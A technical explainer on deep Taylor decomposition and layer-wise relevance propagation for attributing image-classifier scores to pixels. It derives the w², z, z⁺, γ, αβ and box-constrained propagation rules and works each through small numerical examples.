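# Deep Taylor decomposition of neural network outputs and its variant for bounded image inputs

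## What is a relevance score, and why not get it from one Taylor expansion of the whole network?

Deep Taylor decomposition explains one output of a neural network, usually an image classifier, by dividing the value of that output among the inputs. For example, it can divide a network's score for "cat" among the pixels of a photograph. Drawn as an image, the pixels' shares form a heatmap in which the cat should stand out. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method. It is named after the Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a chosen point by its value and slope at that point. The method applies such an expansion to each neuron separately. A single expansion of the whole network would be simpler, but it breaks down for the reasons below.

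A neural network is a chain of layers, and each layer consists of simple units, the neurons. A neuron takes the numbers coming from the layer below, multiplies each by a weight, and adds them up together with a constant, the bias. Write $x_i$ for the inputs of neuron $j$, $w_{ij}$ for the weight between input $i$ and the neuron, and $b_j$ for the bias. The sum

$$z_j = \sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j$$

is the neuron's pre-activation. What the neuron passes upward is its activation, $a_j = \max(0, z_j)$. This cut-off at zero is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Without some nonlinearity of the kind the whole chain would collapse into one weighted sum, and there would be little left to explain. Training sets the weights and biases; the methods discussed here take the trained network as it stands.

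A classifier's output layer has one neuron per class, and the neuron's value is the class score. Most classifiers then apply the softmax function, which turns the scores into positive probabilities that add up to one. The tutorial *Methods for interpreting and understanding deep neural networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) explains the score before the softmax is applied. Below, $f(x)$ is this score for one chosen class and one image $x$. The 2015 paper also assumes that $f(x)$ is never negative, with zero meaning that the object is absent and a positive value meaning that it is present to some degree.

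### Dividing a score among pixels

The relevance $R_i(x)$ of pixel $i$ is the share of $f(x)$ that the method assigns to it. (A colour image has three numbers per pixel, and it is common to add their three relevances.) Montavon and colleagues ask two things of a heatmap. It should be conservative, so that nothing gets lost or invented:

$$\sum_i R_i(x) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x.$$

And it should be positive:

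$$R_i(x) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } x \text{ and } i.$$

They call a heatmap with both properties "consistent." If the score is zero, a consistent heatmap is zero everywhere, because it has no negative values to cancel positive ones.

Because relevance is conserved, one can add it up over a region and read the total as that region's part of the score. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, compared the relevance outside and inside the box around the object for the 20 categories of PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs. Most of the relevance lay inside the box for aeroplanes and sheep, while the surroundings mattered much more for chairs and sofas.

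Requiring positivity means assuming that the network detected no evidence against the class anywhere in the image. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) had not made this assumption in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, where a negative relevance marks a pixel that counts against the class.

The two properties together barely constrain the relevance scores. For an image with $d$ pixels, giving every pixel the same relevance, $f(x)/d$, is consistent, even though the resulting heatmap is uniformly grey. Giving the whole score to the top left pixel and zero to all the others is also consistent. Montavon and colleagues offer both examples, and neither formula uses anything about the network except its final score.

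A less contrived example comes from Bach and colleagues. Suppose that a classifier adds up contributions from its inputs, and that two inputs contribute 3 and −1, for a score of 2. Dividing the score in proportion to the sizes of the contributions, ignoring their signs, gives 1.5 and 0.5. These values are positive and sum to the score, but the second input gets positive relevance even though it lowered the score. Using the contributions themselves, 3 and −1, is also conservative and far more sensible, but it violates positivity.

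Choosing a heatmap therefore requires some further criterion. Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing out a total, are the only division that satisfies a set of four axioms. Sixt and Landgraf (2022) point out in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* that deep Taylor decomposition has no comparable set. Montavon and colleagues effectively concede this, since they doubt that anyone can list every property a meaningful heatmap should have, and they use the choice of algorithm in place of the missing ones. The algorithm's credibility therefore depends on its derivation.

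### Expanding the network at a root point

For a purely linear score, $f(x) = \sum_i x_i w_i$, the derivation is easy: the terms of the sum are the relevances. A Taylor expansion extends this idea to functions that are not linear. Choose a second input $\tilde{x}$ and write

$$f(x) = f(\tilde{x}) + \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Big|_{\tilde{x}} (x_i - \tilde{x}_i) + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the residual, everything that the straight-line approximation misses. If $\tilde{x}$ is a root point, an input at which $f(\tilde{x}) = 0$, the first term on the right vanishes and what remains is a sum over pixels. Each term of that sum becomes a relevance:

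$$R_i(x) = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Big|_{\tilde{x}} \cdot (x_i - \tilde{x}_i).$$

A pixel thus gets a large relevance only if its value differs from its value at the root point and the score is sensitive to that pixel there. Montavon and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical building detector. The root point is the input photograph with the building blurred away, so subtracting it from the original cancels out the surrounding trees and sky and leaves only the building.

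That picture suggests that a good root point should lack the object but otherwise resemble the image as closely as possible. The natural way to make this precise is to take the nearest root. If the function is smooth and the input unrestricted, the line from the nearest root to $x$ is perpendicular to the surface $f = 0$, and so parallel to the gradient there. Each $R_i$ is then a positive multiple of a squared derivative, so none can be negative. Conservation is still not guaranteed, because of $\varepsilon$.

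A network with a single neuron and two inputs is enough to show the arithmetic. Let neuron A compute

$$f_A(x) = \max(0,\; 2x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

and let the input be $x = (1, 1)$, so that the score is 2. Every point on the line $2x_1 + x_2 = 1$ is a root. The gradient on the active side of that line is $(2, 1)$ throughout. (Exactly on the line the slope changes, so one takes the root an infinitesimal step inside the active side.) Four roots give four divisions of the same score:

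| Root point | $x - \tilde{x}$ | $R_1$ | $R_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.6), the nearest | (0.8, 0.4) | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (1, −1) | (0, 2) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| (−0.5, 2) | (1.5, −1) | 3 | −1 | 2 |

All four expansions have zero residual, but their scores differ because each compares $x$ with a different root. In the row for (0, 1), only the first input changes between root and image, so it gets the entire score. The last row breaks positivity because its root has a higher $x_2$ than the image does. If the inputs are brightnesses between 0 and 1, the last two roots are not valid images, which matters for real pixels.

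### Two shortcuts that avoid the search

Two popular methods use the gradient at the image itself, without finding a separate root, and both are special cases of the Taylor expansion.

Sensitivity analysis sets $R_i = (\partial f/\partial x_i)^2$, evaluated at $x$. For neuron A this gives 4 and 1, which sum to 5. The sum is always the squared length of the gradient and has no fixed relation to the score. Montavon and colleagues recover the method, up to a constant factor, by expanding at a point $\tilde{x}$ an infinitesimal step downhill from $x$. Because $\tilde{x}$ is not a root, nearly the whole score remains in the term $f(\tilde{x})$, which is not assigned to any pixel.

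Sensitivity analysis shows the slope of the score, meaning which pixels would make the image more or less of a scooter if they were changed. In the scooter photograph that Samek and colleagues use, parts of the empty street show high sensitivity because painting something like a motorbike there would raise the score, even though the street itself is not evidence for a scooter. They also report a test on ImageNet photographs in which the score fell faster when they disturbed the regions ranked highest by layer-wise relevance propagation, the decomposition method described further down, than when they disturbed those ranked highest by sensitivity analysis.

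Gradient times input sets $R_i = \partial f/\partial x_i \cdot x_i$, again with the gradient at $x$. It is better justified in a ReLU network without biases, where scaling the input by a positive factor scales the score by the same factor. A point very close to the origin then serves as a root, the residual vanishes, and the Taylor formula for $R_i$ reduces to gradient times input. With biases, the $R_i$ no longer sum to the score. Neuron A yields 2 and 1, which total 3, while its score is 2. The difference comes from the bias, which the formula ignores.

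Even where the sum is right, the heatmaps can be poor. When Montavon and colleagues applied this method in their tutorial to a convolutional network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, 38% of the total relevance was negative, far more than the share of pixels that are evidence against the digit. They attribute this to the root point, which is almost all zeros and so too unlike the digit to be a useful comparison. A closer root would be better, but the linear piece containing the input may not have one. In the tutorial's two-dimensional toy function, only two of the seven linear pieces contain a nearer root.

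### Why a single expansion fails on a deep network

Looking for a proper root means solving

$$\min_{\xi} \|\xi - x\|^2 \quad \text{subject to } f(\xi) = 0,$$

with $\xi$ confined to admissible inputs. This takes an iterative search, and every step evaluates the network and its gradient again. The problem is in general not convex, so a search may settle on a point that is not the nearest root or fail to find a root at all. For CaffeNet and GoogleNet, the two ImageNet networks in the 2015 paper, Montavon and colleagues judged the search too expensive to run.

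To find a root with less computation, Bach and colleagues suggest taking another image whose score has the opposite sign and repeatedly bisecting the line between the two images to locate the zero crossing. This always works if the function is continuous. But natural images are sparse among all possible pixel arrays, and points on a straight line between two photographs soon stop looking like photographs. Bach and colleagues therefore expect such roots to give poor decompositions.

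Even if computing time were unlimited and the search did find the nearest root, the result might be worse still. Bach and colleagues warn that a local search can end at an input that looks the same as the original. Such inputs are adversarial examples, which make the score collapse although a human sees no change. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, trace them partly to noise in the gradient and partly to the number of pixels. A 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels. If the score reacted to each with a slope of only 0.01, and one moved each by 0.01 in the unfavourable direction, the score would drop by about 5. The difference $x - \tilde{x}$ is then a faint speckle over the whole image, and a heatmap built from it contains no information about the object. This seems to me the most awkward of the difficulties, because nearness was supposed to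 make a root good.

The other half of the formula, the gradient, is also a problem in deep ReLU networks, because it changes so abruptly from point to point that it locally resembles white noise. This effect is called shattered gradients. Samek and colleagues show it by feeding consecutive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell to VGG-16, a well-known image classifier. The score for "barbell" changes fairly smoothly from frame to frame, but its gradient fluctuates much faster, and so relevances computed from that gradient fluctuate too.

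The noise comes from the geometry of ReLU networks. A ReLU network is linear as long as no neuron switches on or off, so its input space divides into linear regions, which are connected sets of inputs on which the gradient stays the same. A first-order expansion is exact inside one region, but nothing bounds its error outside. Sixt and Landgraf therefore argue that the root must lie in the same linear region as the image, since the gradient may be quite different beyond the border. They see the small size of these regions as the more general problem, because in the worst case the number of regions grows exponentially with the depth of the network.

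Choosing a root close to the image may not avoid this problem. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the common assumption that an image and its adversarial counterpart share a linear region, and found significant non-linear behaviour even within a small perturbation of the image.

A second neuron in the toy network is enough to produce the damage. Let neuron B compute $\max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, and let the output be the sum of A and B. At $x = (1, 1)$ the score is now $2 + 1 = 3$. The nearest root is still (0.2, 0.6), where both neurons are off. But on the way there from $x$, B switches off after five sixths of the distance, while A stays active to the end. The gradient next to the root is therefore A's alone, $(2, 1)$, and the relevances are again 1.6 and 0.4. They add up to 2. A third of the score has gone into the residual, and the expansion offers no way to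 distribute it. (In smooth functions the residual consists of higher-order terms, most of which involve several pixels at once, so dividing it is no easier there.)

Integrated gradients, another attribution method, repairs this while still treating the network as one function. It averages the gradient along the whole line from the root to the image, then multiplies by the difference between the two. In the toy network, the average then includes B's contribution from the five sixths of the line where B is active, and the relevances are about 2.27 and 0.73, which add up to 3. On real networks, however, the maps are often noisy. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) derives a related method with smoothing from Taylor's theorem and reports less noise.

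### One expansion per neuron

Bach and colleagues had proposed a different method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), in July 2015. LRP starts with the score at the output neuron and passes it down layer by layer. Each neuron adds up the shares of relevance it receives from above, then divides the sum among the neurons that feed it. If the shares always add up to the relevance being divided, the total in every layer equals the output score. LRP needs neither a root point nor a derivative.

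LRP needs a rule for dividing a neuron's relevance among its inputs, and the constraints again allow more than one. Bach and colleagues explicitly define LRP by constraints that different algorithms can satisfy. They proposed several formulas, mostly weighting each input by its contribution $x_i w_{ij}$ to the neuron's pre-activation, with parameters for the user to set. Taylor expansion played a minor part, as an approximate way of doing LRP when applied layer by layer.

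In December five of the six authors, with Montavon now in first place, reversed the relation. Montavon and colleagues described the choice among LRP rules as mainly heuristic and proposed to derive such rules from Taylor expansions. The journal version, by Montavon, Lapuschkin and colleagues, *Explaining nonlinear classification decisions with deep Taylor decomposition*, appeared in *Pattern Recognition* in May 2017. (Lapuschkin is the Sebastian Bach of the earlier papers.)

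Deep Taylor decomposition replaces the one intractable expansion with many easy ones. For each neuron that already has some relevance, the method expresses that relevance as a function of the activations in the layer below, finds a root of this function, and expands there. It then adds up the relevance that arrives at each neuron below and continues down to the pixels. These expansions are easy because a single active ReLU neuron is exactly linear up to the point where it switches off, as Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2016) note in *Deep Taylor Decomposition of Neural Networks*. The root lies at that point, so no search is necessary, and the expansion leaves no residual.

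In the toy network the output is the sum of the two activations, so A has relevance 2 and B has relevance 1. A's nearest root is (0.2, 0.6), as before, and expanding there gives the inputs relevances of 1.6 and 0.4. B now has its own root, (0.5, 0.5), where its pre-activation is zero, and expanding there gives the inputs 0.5 each. The inputs' total relevances are 2.1 and 0.9, which add up to the full output of 3. This includes the third that was missing before, because each neuron is now expanded at its own root.

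The result still differs from the 2.27 and 0.73 that integrated gradients gives, although both divisions are conservative and positive. It also depends on choosing the nearest root for each neuron. The table for neuron A lists other roots that are just as exact, and each systematic way of choosing among them leads to a different propagation rule.

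## How is relevance passed from one layer to the layer below?

To derive their rules, Montavon and colleagues use a network small enough to solve by hand. It has one layer of ReLU neurons and an output that adds up their activations:

$$f(x) = \sum_j a_j.$$

Each neuron detects some feature of the input, and the output pools the detections. Neurons A and B from the toy network above form such a network. No bias may be positive ($b_j \le 0$), so an input of all zeros leaves every neuron off and the score has at least one root. Several of the guarantees below fail without this restriction.

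### From the output to the neurons

The output's relevance is the whole score. As a function of the activations, the score is a plain sum with slope 1 in each $a_j$, so expanding it at a root $\tilde a$ gives

$$R_j = a_j - \tilde a_j.$$

Any set of numbers that adds up to zero is a root of this sum. In the toy network, where A has activation 2 and B has activation 1, the root (1, −1) would give A a relevance of 1 and B a relevance of 2. But no ReLU neuron can have an activation of −1. Montavon and colleagues therefore require a root to be admissible, meaning that the layer could actually take those values. Here that means $\tilde a_j \ge 0$ for every $j$, and non-negative numbers add up to zero only if all of them are zero. So $\tilde a = 0$, and

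$$R_j = a_j.$$

Each neuron's relevance is its activation. These relevances are nonnegative and add up to the score. In the next step, there is no longer only one admissible root.

### From a neuron to its inputs

Since $R_j = a_j$, the relevance of neuron $j$ is a known function of the inputs:

$$R_j = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j\Big).$$

If the neuron is off, its relevance is zero, so it has none to divide among its inputs. If it is on, its relevance equals its pre-activation $z_j$, and the roots of this relevance function are the points where $z_j$ is zero. These points form a line when the neuron has two inputs, a plane when it has three, and a hyperplane when it has more.

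To pick one of them, choose a search direction $v$ and step back from the actual input along it, to $\tilde x = x - t v$. The step $t$ has to bring the pre-activation down to zero:

$$\sum_i (x_i - t v_i)\, w_{ij} + b_j = z_j - t \sum_i v_i w_{ij} = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad t = \frac{z_j}{\sum_i v_i w_{ij}}.$$

The slope of an active neuron with respect to input $i$ is $w_{ij}$. The Taylor term for that input is therefore $w_{ij}(x_i - \tilde x_i) = w_{ij}\, t\, v_i$. Insert $t$, write $R_j$ for $z_j$, and add up what the input receives from all neurons:

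$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{v_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} v_{i'} w_{i'j}}\, R_j.$$

This is the general propagation rule, which Montavon and colleagues derive in their supplement. Each neuron may have its own $v$. Only the line along $v$ matters, because doubling or reversing $v$ multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor. The formula is undefined only if $v$ is perpendicular to the weights, in which case moving along $v$ does not change the pre-activation and the line never reaches a root.

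The expansion is exact for any other direction. A fraction $s$ of the way to the root, the pre-activation is $(1-s)\,z_j$, which stays positive until $s = 1$. The neuron therefore stays active with a constant slope all the way to the root, so there is no residual. At the root, the method again takes the slope from the active side, as Sixt and Landgraf note. This works because each neuron has its own root. When A and B shared a root, B switched off along the way and its contribution was lost.

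Conservation follows without any further condition on $v$. For each neuron the fractions add up to one, so

$$\sum_i R_i = \sum_j R_j = f(x).$$

Positivity depends on the direction $v$. An active neuron gives no input a negative share if and only if all the nonzero products $v_i w_{ij}$ have the same sign. The root should also be an admissible input, and whether it is depends on $v$ too.

A neuron with three inputs can show how much the choice matters. Let

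$$x = (0.8,\; 0.2,\; 0), \qquad w = (1,\; -1,\; 0.5), \qquad b = -0.1.$$

Its pre-activation is $0.8 - 0.2 + 0 - 0.1 = 0.5$, so it has a relevance of 0.5 to divide. Input 1 raises the pre-activation and input 2 lowers it. Input 3 has a positive weight but is zero in this example. Three search directions give three quite different answers:

| Rule | Direction $v$ | $\sum_i v_i w_i$ | Step $t$ | Root point | Relevances |
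|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | (1, −1, 0.5) | 2.25 | 0.222 | (0.578, 0.422, −0.111) | (0.222, 0.222, 0.056) |
| z | (0.8, 0.2, 0) | 0.6 | 0.833 | (0.133, 0.033, 0) | (0.667, −0.167, 0) |
| z⁺ | (0.8, 0, 0) | 0.8 | 0.625 | (0.3, 0.2, 0) | (0.5, 0, 0) |

### The w²-rule: go to the nearest root

If the inputs can be any real numbers, the nearest root is always admissible. The shortest way to it follows the gradient, which for a single neuron is the weight vector, so $v_i = w_{ij}$. With this direction, the general rule turns into

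$$R_i = \sum_j R_j\, \frac{w_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i'} w_{i'j}^2}.$$

The squared weights of the example neuron are 1, 1 and 0.25. The root in the table is correct because $0.578 - 0.422 - 0.056 - 0.1 = 0$.

Two of the scores make sense only when the inputs are compared with their values at the root. Input 2 lowered the activation, yet it receives as much relevance as input 1. Its value of 0.2 is below its root value of 0.422, so part of the neuron's activation comes from input 2 being low. Input 3 is zero but receives 0.056 because its root value is −0.111, so it counts as having been raised to zero. If the inputs were brightnesses or the activations of other ReLU neurons, they could not be negative, and a comparison with −0.111 would have no meaning. Montavon and colleagues therefore derive the rule for unbounded inputs.

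Positivity holds because squares are never negative. The denominator can be zero only if all the neuron's weights are zero. In that case the neuron's pre-activation equals its bias, which is not positive, so the neuron has no relevance to redistribute.

The fractions depend only on the weights, so the example neuron divides its relevance in the ratio 4 : 4 : 1 for every input that activates it. Montavon and colleagues note that this resembles older formulas that rank a network's inputs by the absolute size of their weights. Unlike those rankings, the combined heatmap varies from image to image, because $R_j$ does.

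The w²-rule was tested on a one-layer network with 400 ReLU neurons. Each image showed two handwritten digits side by side, and the network learned to output 100 if one of them was a digit from 0 to 3, and 0 otherwise. Training kept the biases at or below zero. As the proof requires, the rule's heatmaps were positive and summed to the score. A single Taylor expansion of the whole network, taken at the nearest input where the score had dropped below a tenth of its value, left a large part of the score unaccounted for. But the w² heatmaps were blurred and did not line up perfectly with the digits. The fixed ratios probably explain much of this, since a neuron spreads its relevance over its whole pattern of weights, regardless of where the ink is.

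### The z-rule: shrink the input towards zero

Another option is to scale the whole input down until the neuron switches off. The search direction is then the input itself, $v_i = x_i$, and the rule is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'} w_{i'j}}\, R_j.$$

The example neuron switches off when the input is scaled to a sixth of its size, at $(0.133, 0.033, 0)$, since $0.133 - 0.033 - 0.1 = 0$. Input 3 now receives nothing because scaling leaves its value at zero. Input 2 receives −0.167, which is negative because input 2 lowers the neuron's output.

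The restriction on the biases is essential here because it keeps the root between the input and the origin. The denominator equals $z_j - b_j$, so the step is $t = z_j/(z_j - b_j)$, which lies between 0 and 1 exactly when $b_j \le 0$. Any domain that contains the segment from the input to the origin works, such as all real numbers, the non-negative numbers, or a box around zero. A positive bias can put the root beyond the origin or on the far side of the input, and if it makes the denominator zero, there is no root on the line. Sixt and Landgraf observe that the root can contain negative values even when the input does not, but for a single neuron of this kind, this requires a positive bias.

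They also object to the usual reason for the restriction, that it makes the origin a root. With a bias of −1, a neuron is zero at the origin, but so is its gradient, so every term of a Taylor expansion there vanishes. The same happens with the example neuron, whose pre-activation at the origin is −0.1. The objection is correct about the origin, and it undermines the claim that the restriction makes an ordinary Taylor decomposition of the whole score possible. It does not affect the z-rule, whose root is the first zero on the way to the origin, where the slope on the active side is still $w$. The restriction is still useful for the z-rule because it guarantees that this root exists.

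The z-rule does not guarantee positivity. Worse, its positive and negative shares can be much larger than the relevance they divide. If input 2 of the example neuron rises from 0.2 to 0.69, the pre-activation falls to 0.01, and the z-rule gives input 1 about 0.073 and input 2 about −0.063. Relevance is still conserved, but each share is at least six times as large in magnitude as the total.

*Investigating the influence of noise and distractors on the interpretation* (2016) argues that the search direction should follow from a model of how the data arise, including their noise, instead of from the range of permitted inputs. On this view, using the z-rule means assuming that the data contain no noise and that every direction in the input is informative. Stepping back along $v = x$ removes everything in the input at the same rate, whether or not it relates to the object.

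### The z⁺-rule: shrink only what activates the neuron

When the inputs are themselves ReLU activations, they are never negative. A search direction can then be found that gives both an admissible root and non-negative shares. It lowers only the inputs with positive weights and leaves the others where they are: $v_i = x_i$ if $w_{ij} > 0$, and $v_i = 0$ otherwise. Write $w_{ij}^+$ for the positive part of a weight, which is the weight itself if it is positive and zero if not. The rule is

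$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'} w_{i'j}^+}\, R_j.$$

For the example neuron, this means lowering input 1 from 0.8 to 0.3 and changing nothing else. The result is a root because $0.3 - 0.2 - 0.1 = 0$, and input 1 gets the entire relevance of 0.5. Input 2 has the same value in the image and at the root, so its share is zero and the heatmap no longer shows that it lowered the neuron's output.

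An admissible root exists for any active neuron. Lowering all the inputs with positive weights to zero leaves only the inputs with negative weights, which can only reduce the pre-activation, and the bias, which is not positive. The neuron is therefore off at this end of the path and on at the other, so there is a root in between. This root is admissible because every point on the path is non-negative. The shares are also non-negative, since each is a product of non-negative numbers divided by a positive sum. If the sum is zero instead, nothing was activating the neuron, and its relevance is zero.

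This last step fails if the bias is positive. Suppose the example neuron has a bias of 0.5 and receives the input (0, 0.2, 0). Its pre-activation is 0.3, so it is active, but only because of the bias. All the terms $x_i w_i^+$ are zero, so the rule cannot assign the 0.3 to any input. Montavon and colleagues therefore recommend in their tutorial keeping biases at or below zero during training. Negative inputs cause a different failure, because a negative input with a positive weight contributes a negative product and positivity is no longer guaranteed. Image pixels are often negative after preprocessing, and the method has a separate rule for them, the $z^B$-rule.

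The z⁺ root is also not the nearest root among non-negative inputs. For the example neuron, the nearest is (0.55, 0.45, 0), about 0.35 from the input, while the z⁺ root is 0.5 away. Expanding at the nearer point would give a relevance of 0.25 to each of the first two inputs. Montavon and colleagues acknowledge that their rule does not search the whole permitted space. The nearest root in a restricted space can be hard to find, so they search only along a line where a root must exist and can be computed with a closed formula. The z⁺-rule therefore depends on the decision to hold the inhibiting inputs fixed, as well as on the inputs being non-negative. Whether the freedom to make such decisions undermines the theory is discussed later.

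The γ-rule, a later proposal that Sixt and Landgraf include in their list of search directions, is a compromise between the z-rule and the z⁺-rule. It moves along the whole input but favours the parts with positive weights, with $v_i = (1+\gamma)x_i$ where the weight is positive and $v_i = x_i$ elsewhere. At $\gamma = 0$ it is the z-rule, and as $\gamma$ grows it approaches the z⁺-rule. With $\gamma = 1$, the example neuron assigns 0.571 and −0.071 to its first two inputs, so input 2 still receives negative relevance, but less than half as much as under the z-rule.

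### How the older LRP rules fit in

Most of these formulas existed before the Taylor argument. The basic rule of Bach and colleagues looks like the z-rule but divides by the whole pre-activation $z_j$, including the bias:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j.$$

For the example neuron it gives 0.8, −0.2 and 0, which add up to 0.6 although the neuron's relevance is only 0.5. Bach and colleagues explain that the shares sum to $R_j(1 - b_j/z_j)$, so a negative bias adds relevance and a positive one absorbs it. The deep Taylor version leaves the bias out of the denominator and conserves relevance exactly. Both versions are called LRP-0, and without biases they are the same rule. *Software for dataset-wide XAI*, which describes software for computing heatmaps, gives the version with the bias and notes that it is equivalent to gradient times input. The deep Taylor version is not equivalent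 to gradient times input when biases are nonzero.

The review *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) derives LRP-0 from an expansion at zero. For the example neuron, this works only if one extends the active side's straight line to the origin, where its value is −0.1. The origin is therefore not a root of that line, and the shares add up to 0.6 because they leave out the −0.1.

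A small $z_j$ in the denominator can produce very large shares. The ε-rule of Bach and colleagues prevents this by adding a positive constant $\epsilon$ (unrelated to the Taylor residual) to the denominator. For an active neuron, the fraction becomes $x_i w_{ij}/(z_j + \epsilon)$. The user chooses $\epsilon$, and a large value absorbs much of the relevance. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, the example neuron passes on only 0.3 of its 0.5. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the shares are 0.667 and −0.167, the same as under the deep Taylor z-rule, because this $\epsilon$ equals $-b_j$. It cancels the bias and leaves the sum $\sum_i x_i w_{ij}$ in the denominator. For a neuron with a negative bias, the deep Taylor z-rule is thus an ε-rule whose constant is set by the neuron's bias. This fits Montavon and colleagues' claim that their derivation yields rules similar to the earlier ones, with definite values for parameters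 that users had set by trial.

The z⁺-rule has an even closer relative. The αβ-rule divides relevance separately among the contributions that raise a neuron's pre-activation and those that lower it. In the notation of the tutorial by Montavon and colleagues, for non-negative inputs, it is

$$R_i = \sum_j \left(\alpha\, \frac{x_i w_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'} w_{i'j}^+} - \beta\, \frac{x_i w_{ij}^-}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'} w_{i'j}^-}\right) R_j, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1,$$

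where $w_{ij}^-$ is the negative part of a weight. (In the 2015 paper Bach and colleagues write a plus sign and require $\alpha + \beta = 1$, so their $\beta$ has the opposite sign. They also include the bias in the denominators.) With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ only the first fraction remains, which is the z⁺-rule. The bias makes no difference in this case, because only its positive part would enter that fraction, and the network has no positive biases.

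Another common setting, $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, gives the example neuron's inputs relevances of 1, −0.5 and 0. Dividing each relevance by its weight gives the difference between the input and the root, which puts the root at (−0.2, −0.3, 0). The neuron is zero there, since $-0.2 + 0.3 - 0.1 = 0$, but two of the root's values are negative. If the inputs are ReLU activations, this root is inadmissible, and the Taylor argument supports the first setting but not this one.

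Admissible roots do not guarantee better heatmaps, though. When Montavon and colleagues compared the two families, $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ worked well on CaffeNet, produced heatmaps that were too sparse on GoogleNet, and left much negative relevance on the handwritten digits. The deep Taylor heatmaps looked much the same in every case. But the older rules gave sharper heatmaps and put very little relevance on irrelevant parts of the image. Montavon and colleagues left the explanation to future work.

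## Why do bounded pixel values need a rule of their own?

Suppose the three inputs of the example neuron are pixel brightnesses, with 0 for black and 1 for white. The weights are still (1, −1, 0.5), the bias is −0.1 and the image is (0.8, 0.2, 0). The w²-rule expands the neuron at the root (0.578, 0.422, −0.111). The third value is below 0, so this root is not a possible image.

The z⁺-rule does better in this case because its root, (0.3, 0.2, 0), is a possible image and its shares cannot be negative when all pixel values are zero or above. But preprocessing often subtracts an average value from the pixels, which makes some inputs negative and others positive.

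Subtracting 0.5 from every pixel changes the image to (0.3, −0.3, −0.5) and the permitted range to −0.5 to 0.5. The neuron's bias has to rise from −0.1 to 0.15 for it to respond to each image as before. Only the coding of brightness has changed, and the pre-activation is still 0.5. But the z⁺-rule now divides this relevance of 0.5 in proportion to $x_i w_i^+$, which is 0.3, 0 and −0.25 for the three pixels. These numbers add up to only 0.05, so the relevances are 3, 0 and −2.5. The corresponding root is (−2.7, −0.3, 4.5), far outside the permitted range.

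Negative pixels can cause the same problem without a positive bias. With the original bias of −0.1, the input (0, −0.5, 0) gives the neuron a pre-activation of 0.4, because the product of a negative pixel and a negative weight is positive. All the products $x_i w_i^+$ are zero, so the z⁺-rule cannot divide the 0.4 among the pixels. The rule's proof relies on inputs with negative weights never raising the pre-activation, which holds only if the inputs are non-negative.

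Pixel values have both a lower and an upper limit, whereas ReLU activations have only a lower one. Montavon and colleagues use both limits to derive a separate rule for the step that redistributes relevance onto the pixels. They call it the $z^B$-rule, where $B$ stands for the box of admissible images.

### Searching towards the minimum corner

Let $l_i$ and $h_i$ be the lowest and highest admissible values of input $i$. The box contains every image with $l_i \le x_i \le h_i$ for all $i$. To find the point of the box where the pre-activation of neuron $j$ is smallest, one can treat each input separately, because the pre-activation is a sum with one term per input. An input with a positive weight should be as low as possible, and an input with a negative weight as high as possible. The result is the neuron's minimum corner:

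$$c_i^{(j)} = \begin{cases} l_i & \text{if } w_{ij} > 0, \\ h_i & \text{if } w_{ij} < 0. \end{cases}$$

An input with zero weight has no effect on the neuron and can keep its value. Each neuron has its own minimum corner. For a neuron that detects a bright stripe on a dark background, the minimum corner is an image of a black stripe on a white background.

The search for a root runs from the image straight towards this corner, so the search direction is $v_i = x_i - c_i^{(j)}$. In the general propagation rule, each input's share depends on the product $v_i w_{ij}$. Call this product $q_{ij}$. It equals

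$$q_{ij} = (x_i - l_i)\, w_{ij}^+ + (x_i - h_i)\, w_{ij}^-,$$

where $w_{ij}^+$ and $w_{ij}^-$ are again the positive and negative parts of the weight, so at least one of the two terms is always zero. The $z^B$-rule is then

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{q_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} q_{i'j}}\, R_j.$$

Montavon and colleagues write the numerator multiplied out, as $x_i w_{ij} - l_i w_{ij}^+ - h_i w_{ij}^-$, which is the z-rule's numerator plus two terms that do not depend on the image. They note that this resembles the ε-rule, but the added terms here ensure positivity rather than prevent division by zero. Because these terms appear in the numerator as well as the denominator, they absorb no relevance.

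The numbers $q_{ij}$ have a simple meaning. If pixel $i$ alone moves from its value in the image to its value at the corner, the pre-activation falls by $q_{ij}$. The pre-activation is linear, so the falls caused by the individual pixels add up, in whatever order one moves them. Writing $z_j(x)$ for the pre-activation at the point $x$, this gives

$$\sum_i q_{ij} = z_j(x) - z_j(c^{(j)}).$$

The denominator is therefore the total drop in pre-activation from the image to the minimum corner, and each pixel's share of the relevance equals its share of that drop.

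### When the rule is consistent, and when the box contains a root

Positivity follows from the signs of the factors. For an admissible image, $x_i - l_i$ is never negative and $x_i - h_i$ is never positive. The first difference is multiplied by $w_{ij}^+$, which is at least zero, and the second by $w_{ij}^-$, which is at most zero. Both products are therefore non-negative, and so is $q_{ij}$. Conservation holds, as it does for any search direction, because each neuron's fractions add up to one.

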